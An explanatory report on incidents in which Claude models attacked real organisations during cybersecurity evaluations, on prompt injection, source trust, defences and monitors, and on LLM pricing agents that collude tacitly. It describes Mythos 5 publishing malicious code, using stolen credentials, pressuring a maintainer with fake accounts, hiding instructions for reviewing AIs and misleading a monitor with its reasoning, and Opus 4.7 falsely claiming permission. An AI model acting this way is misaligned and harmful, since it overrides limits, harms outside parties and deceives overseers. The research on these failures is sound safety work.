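In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mostly to the models' false belief, based on the prompts, that the real systems were part of the exercise. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

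Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also added a fourth incident. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. The two faults it now named were biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

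In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had noted that the repository's website looked like the real internet. In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package there would be wrong if the internet was real, then concluded that the internet was simulated.

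Anthropic showed other instances of Mythos 5 each tool result from this run without the rest of the context, and those instances classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly described the results that way for only three of its actions (1 per cent). It described them as part of the simulation for 72 per cent of actions and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27 per cent.

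These rates are not directly comparable. The separate instances had to answer a question that the original model often didn't raise, though when the original model did take a view, it nearly always chose the simulation. The separate instances also hadn't seen the prompt's claim that there was no internet access, which would have given even an unbiased agent some reason to doubt what it saw.

The change in the model's answers over time is better evidence of bias. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might reached about 88 per cent soon after the model decided to publish the package. It fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published, around action 1,400. Signs of a real system accumulated throughout, so an unbiased reader should not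 have become more confident that the system was simulated. The share jumped back to about 40 per cent after a compaction late in the run, which suggests that the history in the context had been shaping the answers.

### What happened when researchers edited the transcript

Anthropic also changed the evidence in the transcript and let the model continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, clearer signs of a real system made it more likely to mention in its reasoning that the target might be real. The share of continuations that did so rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45 per cent.

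A line stating outright that a host was live on the public internet worked much better. With that line, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's systems after different edits, counting cases where it only read pages.

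| Edit to the transcript | Acted against the real system (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67 |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23 |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 |

More evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, because the model already accepted that it was. Its behaviour depended on whether it had permission, a question it almost never raised unprompted. In 75 per cent of samples, it first told the researchers that it had permission. When they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

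### False belief, motivated reasoning or indifference

The simplest explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is still that a false prompt gave it a false belief. This fits with the model mostly stopping when the evidence was unambiguous. But it does not explain why the model acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent), because the audience for an answer is not evidence about the internet.

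Motivated reasoning would mean that pressure to finish the task changed how the model read the evidence. Some of Mythos 5's answers fit this closely. When it admitted a chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent, so it changed its stated belief to suit its actions far more often than the reverse.

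A cleaner test would keep the prompt and the evidence the same and change only whether concluding "this is real" would end the task. If the model's conclusion then changed, the evidence could not be the reason. Anthropic ran a related test on an internal research model whose assigned target had shut down partway through the task. When the model could end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. This shows that the model would stop if it could, but not that it would have read the evidence more accurately.

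Researchers can test whether a model's stated beliefs influence its actions by changing the statement and seeing whether the action changes. With the internal research model, the action did change. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed away from a real company in every replay. It did so in 14 per cent of replays after a neutral statement, and in none after a statement that the internet was simulated.

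The evidence for a gap between statements and actions is stronger for Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with the model and later recreated it in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. The models may have failed to consider the harm when nobody asked about it, or they may have considered it and been willing to cause it. Asking the question before every action and keeping the answer in the context would help distinguish these explanations.

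Even a sincere belief in the simulation would not have justified the attack unless the model was almost certain. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $B$ the benefit of going ahead if it is simulated, and $H$ the harm if it is real. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)B > pH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, $p$ must be below about 1 per cent. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1–2 per cent or less when the researchers asked why it was proceeding. It argued that its next step was not itself the harmful one. By this standard, recklessness is a separate fault, because a model can estimate the risk correctly and still accept too much of it.

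### Models that recognise a test

The testers in the AISI incident had enabled internet access on purpose, so a mistaken connection cannot explain it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged the code-sharing site GitHub to be "genuinely real". But it apparently treated the developers there as part of the test.

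Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulated version of such tasks. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning. The situation was in fact simulated, so it is hard to predict what the same model would do in a real one.

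XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so awareness of being tested could have affected them too.

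Such awareness is common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for a model that has already mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

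### Information from the wrong source

An agent can also rely on the wrong source in routine work. Suppose an email agent has to send a contract to Alice. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, an outdated address from the agent's memory and a stranger's note naming other recipients. Picking the right address does not show whether the other items influenced its choice.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether labelling a statement's source as trusted or untrusted changes a model's action. They used 450 tasks and five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They added one statement to a prompt that already contained everything the model needed, then changed only the source label. The model's action changed in 5.4 per cent of cases when the statement contradicted the correct action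 and in 1.7 per cent when it supported that action.

Neither figure is an error rate, since distrusting a stranger's claim can correct an action. The models were wrong in 6.7 per cent of cases without the added statement, 9.5 per cent with an untrusted contradiction and 12.2 per cent with a trusted one. They therefore gave less weight to untrusted text but did not ignore it. Some of the errors after a trusted contradiction may have been reasonable, because the researchers still counted the original action as correct.

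Correct information can hide a model's reliance on the wrong source. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. The same pattern of right, wrong and right answers appeared in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons. An agent like this could pass a test and then fail in use when a lookup returns nothing. The tasks deliberately mixed conflicting sources, so this rate does not indicate how often the pattern occurs in practice.

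### Planted instructions

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions where an agent will read them, such as on a web page or in an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Ordinary software usually keeps commands and data apart, so a word processor can display a letter without carrying out the requests in it. A language model receives both as tokens. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep commands and data apart instruction boundary collapse. Harnesses such as Codex label each item with a role, but only training determines how closely the model follows the labels.

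Instruction tuning makes this harder because it trains a model to follow instructions. The model cannot ignore every instruction from outside the user's message, because a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the program's installation guide. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to. Agents can also write such instructions. iTnews reported that Mythos 5 hid instructions for other AI coding assistants that might review its code in the AISI incident.

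Even a low success rate for planted instructions matters when an agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. If each planted instruction works with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is $1-(1-q)^n$. With a success rate of 0.5 per cent and 200 attempts, this is 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will usually resist exact copies of it, but an attacker can learn from a failure and change the wording.

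### Defences

Written rules about which sources to trust help some models. The error rates above come from prompts that included such rules. Without them, errors after an untrusted contradiction rose from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent. The rules cut errors from 20.8 to 2.7 per cent for a Mistral model but made no clear difference for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They also reduced errors after trusted contradictions, so they seem to have made the models more accurate in general without making them much better at telling sources apart.

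A rule's position in the context also affects whether a model follows it. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets at points where Mythos 5 was close to a harmful action. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last item in the context, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The weaker effect of an earlier reminder resembles agents' tendency to copy their own past behaviour, and a harness could counter it by repeating the limits before every action.

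Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If a claim turns out to be false, the agent has to work out what else might be false, whereas an instruction applies whether or not a connection exists.

A separate monitor can block an action before the harness carries it out, but the agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. With the internal research model, the same monitor caught the incident only because the reasoning mentioned the harm. Checking each transcript with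 and without the reasoning would have caught both cases.

Limits on what an agent can do are more dependable because they do not rely on anyone's judgement of the text. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to check that each task can be solved. A company could let an agent read incoming email but require a person's approval before it sends anything. A planted instruction might still distort the agent's summary of a message, but the agent could not email the company's files to anyone without that approval.

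## Agents that set prices against each other

In an ordinary bandit problem, each option's average reward stays fixed while the agent learns. This changes when other learners share the environment. If two shops let agents set their prices, each agent's sales depend on the other's price, and its history includes the other's reactions. Experiments since 2024 have found that language-model agents in this position often keep prices high without being told to cooperate.

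### Why firms undercut each other

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The competitive price is $1.473, because when both firms charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is $1.925.

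| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 | $1.473 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| $1.925 | $1.925 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| $1.660 | $1.925 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

When both firms charge the monopoly price, A can gain $7.4 in one round by undercutting B. But if B responds by charging the competitive price from then on, A loses $11.5 in every later round. Let $\delta$ be the value of a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile for A if

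$$\frac{33.8}{1-\delta} \ge 41.2 + \frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least about 0.39. Patient firms can therefore keep prices high without ever talking to each other, as long as each expects the other to punish a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### High prices without instructions to collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete in this market for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent saw its production cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It also saw the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The prompt did not give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a language model, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

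The researchers compared two prompts, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and told the agent that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The researchers did 21 runs with each prompt. In the last 50 rounds, agents with the second prompt charged $1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents with the first prompt charged significantly more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their profits were close to the monopoly level.

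The second prompt's remark about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether lower prices sell more, they said yes all 20 times. As with defaults and nudges in single-agent choices, the wording seems to have changed how the model used what it already knew.

High prices persisted when demand varied randomly, when one product was better than the other, and when the two firms used different prompts. The average price was still about $1.69 when the agents were instructed to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion. The August 2026 revision of the paper adds a test of GPT-5.2 with the first prompt, in which the average price was $1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

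Agents can also avoid competition by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), pairs of identical models decided how much of two products to make. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up the only seller of one product, and consumers received about 73 per cent of the benefit they would have had under competition. Once an agent had left a market, it never returned, although returning would have raised its profit in the short run. Each agent had lower costs for one of the products, which gave it a reason to specialise, but the agents still divided the markets when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

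### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for the reasons behind their high prices, which the prices alone could not show. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents given the first prompt, which led to higher prices, wrote about 60 per cent of the 221.

To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. The agent then chose a price given the same market history. Its price was on average $0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by $0.038. Since the researchers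 erased the insights in both tests, the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that written concern about price wars can raise a price, but such concern explains only a small part of the total effect. The test covered rounds 2 to 13, not the later rounds in which prices had settled. Agents also rarely mentioned price wars, although they might act on this concern without writing it down.

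Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after the rival did, which they interpret as consistent with punishment. With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of $0.10 was associated with a cut of about $0.01 in the next round. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that prices also move together when firms care only about current profit. By their calculation, such a firm would respond to a $0.10 cut by lowering its own price by $0.03 to $0.04, so the GPT-4 agents' smaller response is weak evidence of punishment.

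Tran and Yu tested directly whether agents punish a rival's price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original market. Only one of nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2 with the prompt from Fish and colleagues, punished price cuts. It matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like results.

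Other agents set high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten should not affect a firm's strategy, but it greatly changed how far above the competitive level Qwen3-8B set its prices. This suggests the model was anchoring on the numbers. Most agents that wrote about price wars never engaged in one.

These findings are compatible if an agent can keep its price high because it predicts a punishment that its rival would never carry out. Tran and Yu produced something similar by training the weights of a small model. When the model trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to punish a cut. Training against a rival that kept undercutting taught it, in some runs, to match the cuts. Two copies of either version earned nearly monopoly profits, but undercutting would have lost money only against the version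 that matched cuts.

### When high prices break down

Firms have a much stronger incentive to undercut each other in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), because the cheapest firm gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to produce, and no customer pays more than 0.36. If two firms charge 0.36 and share 1,000 customers, each earns 130. A firm that cuts its price by one step of 0.013 earns 247. Undercutting should continue until prices are at most two steps above cost.

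Gemini 3 Flash agents built like those of Fish and colleagues still kept prices high in this market, and consumers received 15 per cent of the available benefit. Agents using the same model in a different harness competed prices down, and consumers received 95 per cent. In the second harness, the agents saw a summary of their own results instead of the full history with the rival's prices, and every 25 or 50 rounds they chose a probability for each price.

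Bichler and colleagues then changed these features one at a time in the market from the first example. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price. Using the whole second harness reduced that gap to 13 per cent of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices.

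However, hiding the rival's prices does not guarantee competition. In one run, an agent that could not see them learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival kept returning to them. The two prices rose and fell in cycles. Over the last 100 rounds, the agent undercut its rival about three quarters of the time and took 71 per cent of the profit.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ. They mostly used DeepSeek-R1 and set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. Q-learning, which appears in the table below, is an older reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action.

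| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22 |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10 |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7 |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm | 2 to 8 |
| One 32-billion- and one 14-billion-parameter model | 21 |
| Three patient agents | 36 |
| Four patient agents | 11 |
| Five patient agents | 3 |

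Differences between sellers do not always help consumers. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers does not reliably lower prices either, since three agents charged higher prices than two did. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents all settled at the highest possible price.

### What a regret guarantee would rule out

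For repeated games, researchers often replace the regret used in bandit problems with external regret, which compares an agent's profit with that of the best single price against the prices the rival actually charged:

$$R_T = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi(p, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t, b_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's price, $b_t$ is the rival's and $\pi$ is the agent's profit. An agent has no external regret if $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero or below as $T$ grows.

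Two agents that always charge $1.925 fail this test, because each could have earned $7.4 more per round by charging $1.66. The guarantee therefore rules out a permanent monopoly price in this market, but agents whose prices vary together can satisfy it and still charge more than the competitive price. Swap regret is a stricter measure that also counts what an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one particular price with another. According to Bichler and colleagues, if neither firm has swap regret in the market where the cheapest seller gets all the sales, average profits are at most the margin of a single price step.

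UCB's usual guarantee assumes that each option's average payoff is fixed, so it doesn't apply when the rival is learning too. Two UCB algorithms playing against each other kept prices near the maximum even after ten million rounds.

General language models have no such guarantee. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tests them in online learning problems and repeated games, and finds cases where their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It also proposes a training objective, regret-loss, that provably encourages no-regret behaviour.

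A seller may not want an agent with no external regret, because external regret ignores how the rival would have reacted to different prices. Against a rival that punishes any price cut forever, an agent that charges $1.925 for 300 rounds earns about $10,100 and has an external regret of about $2,200. If it had undercut the rival in the first round and then charged the competitive price, it would have earned only about $6,700. Policy regret accounts for these reactions. An agent can even exploit them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed this by training one model to steer what another learned between games.

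### Remedies and the law

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and Fish and colleagues' two prompts. The first added a warning to the prompt that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from an agent's profit, based on how much it had overcharged so far and the probability of detection. The third added a seller that chose random prices around the old competitive price. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds of seven runs per prompt.

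| Remedy | First prompt | Second prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Random seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

The prompt's wording again affected prices, but the second prompt did not lead to high prices with this model. Damages worked better than the warning, although nobody told the agents about them and their plans showed no clear awareness of a penalty. The agents apparently responded to the lower profits in their history. The random seller had the largest effect, but a regulator cannot easily add a real competitor to a market, and prices below the competitive level are not necessarily the right target.

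Competition law is difficult to apply here because it targets agreements, and these agents never made one. Merchants could each, in good faith, instruct a language model only to maximise profit and still end up charging collusive prices. Asking the model beforehand whether it would collude may not help, because GPT-4's answer to Fish and colleagues was that it would not. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

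Researchers disagree about what regulators should measure. Keppo and colleagues argue for measuring outcomes, because high prices harm consumers whatever their cause, and nobody can reliably determine a model's intentions. Tran and Yu respond that the right remedy depends on the cause. Stopping agents from punishing each other's price cuts would not fix an agent that overcharges because it misjudges the market. A regulator could use prices to detect harm, then force price cuts in a copy of the market to find the cause. The test would have to use the seller's actual harness.

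### Choosing which agents to rely on

When agents work together, each may have to find out which of the others give reliable answers. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* tests this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two helpers to answer arithmetic questions. One helper is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one helper within the first few rounds, even when it was the worse one.

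The loss was small here, at most five correct answers per run on average, and 50 questions are too few to identify the better helper reliably.

Committing early to one helper is a more serious problem when the helpers differ greatly in ability. In a group of four models working on difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B in 294 of 297 interactions. An agent that relies on one helper also has fewer chances to notice that helper's faults, which could include the test exploits that spread between coding agents.

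In a group of ten agents that each had different documents, telling the agents to balance exploration and exploitation led to more regret than choosing helpers at random. A version of contextual UCB did much better at choosing helpers with the same information, but it learned from scores based on the correct answers, which agents in ordinary use often do not have.
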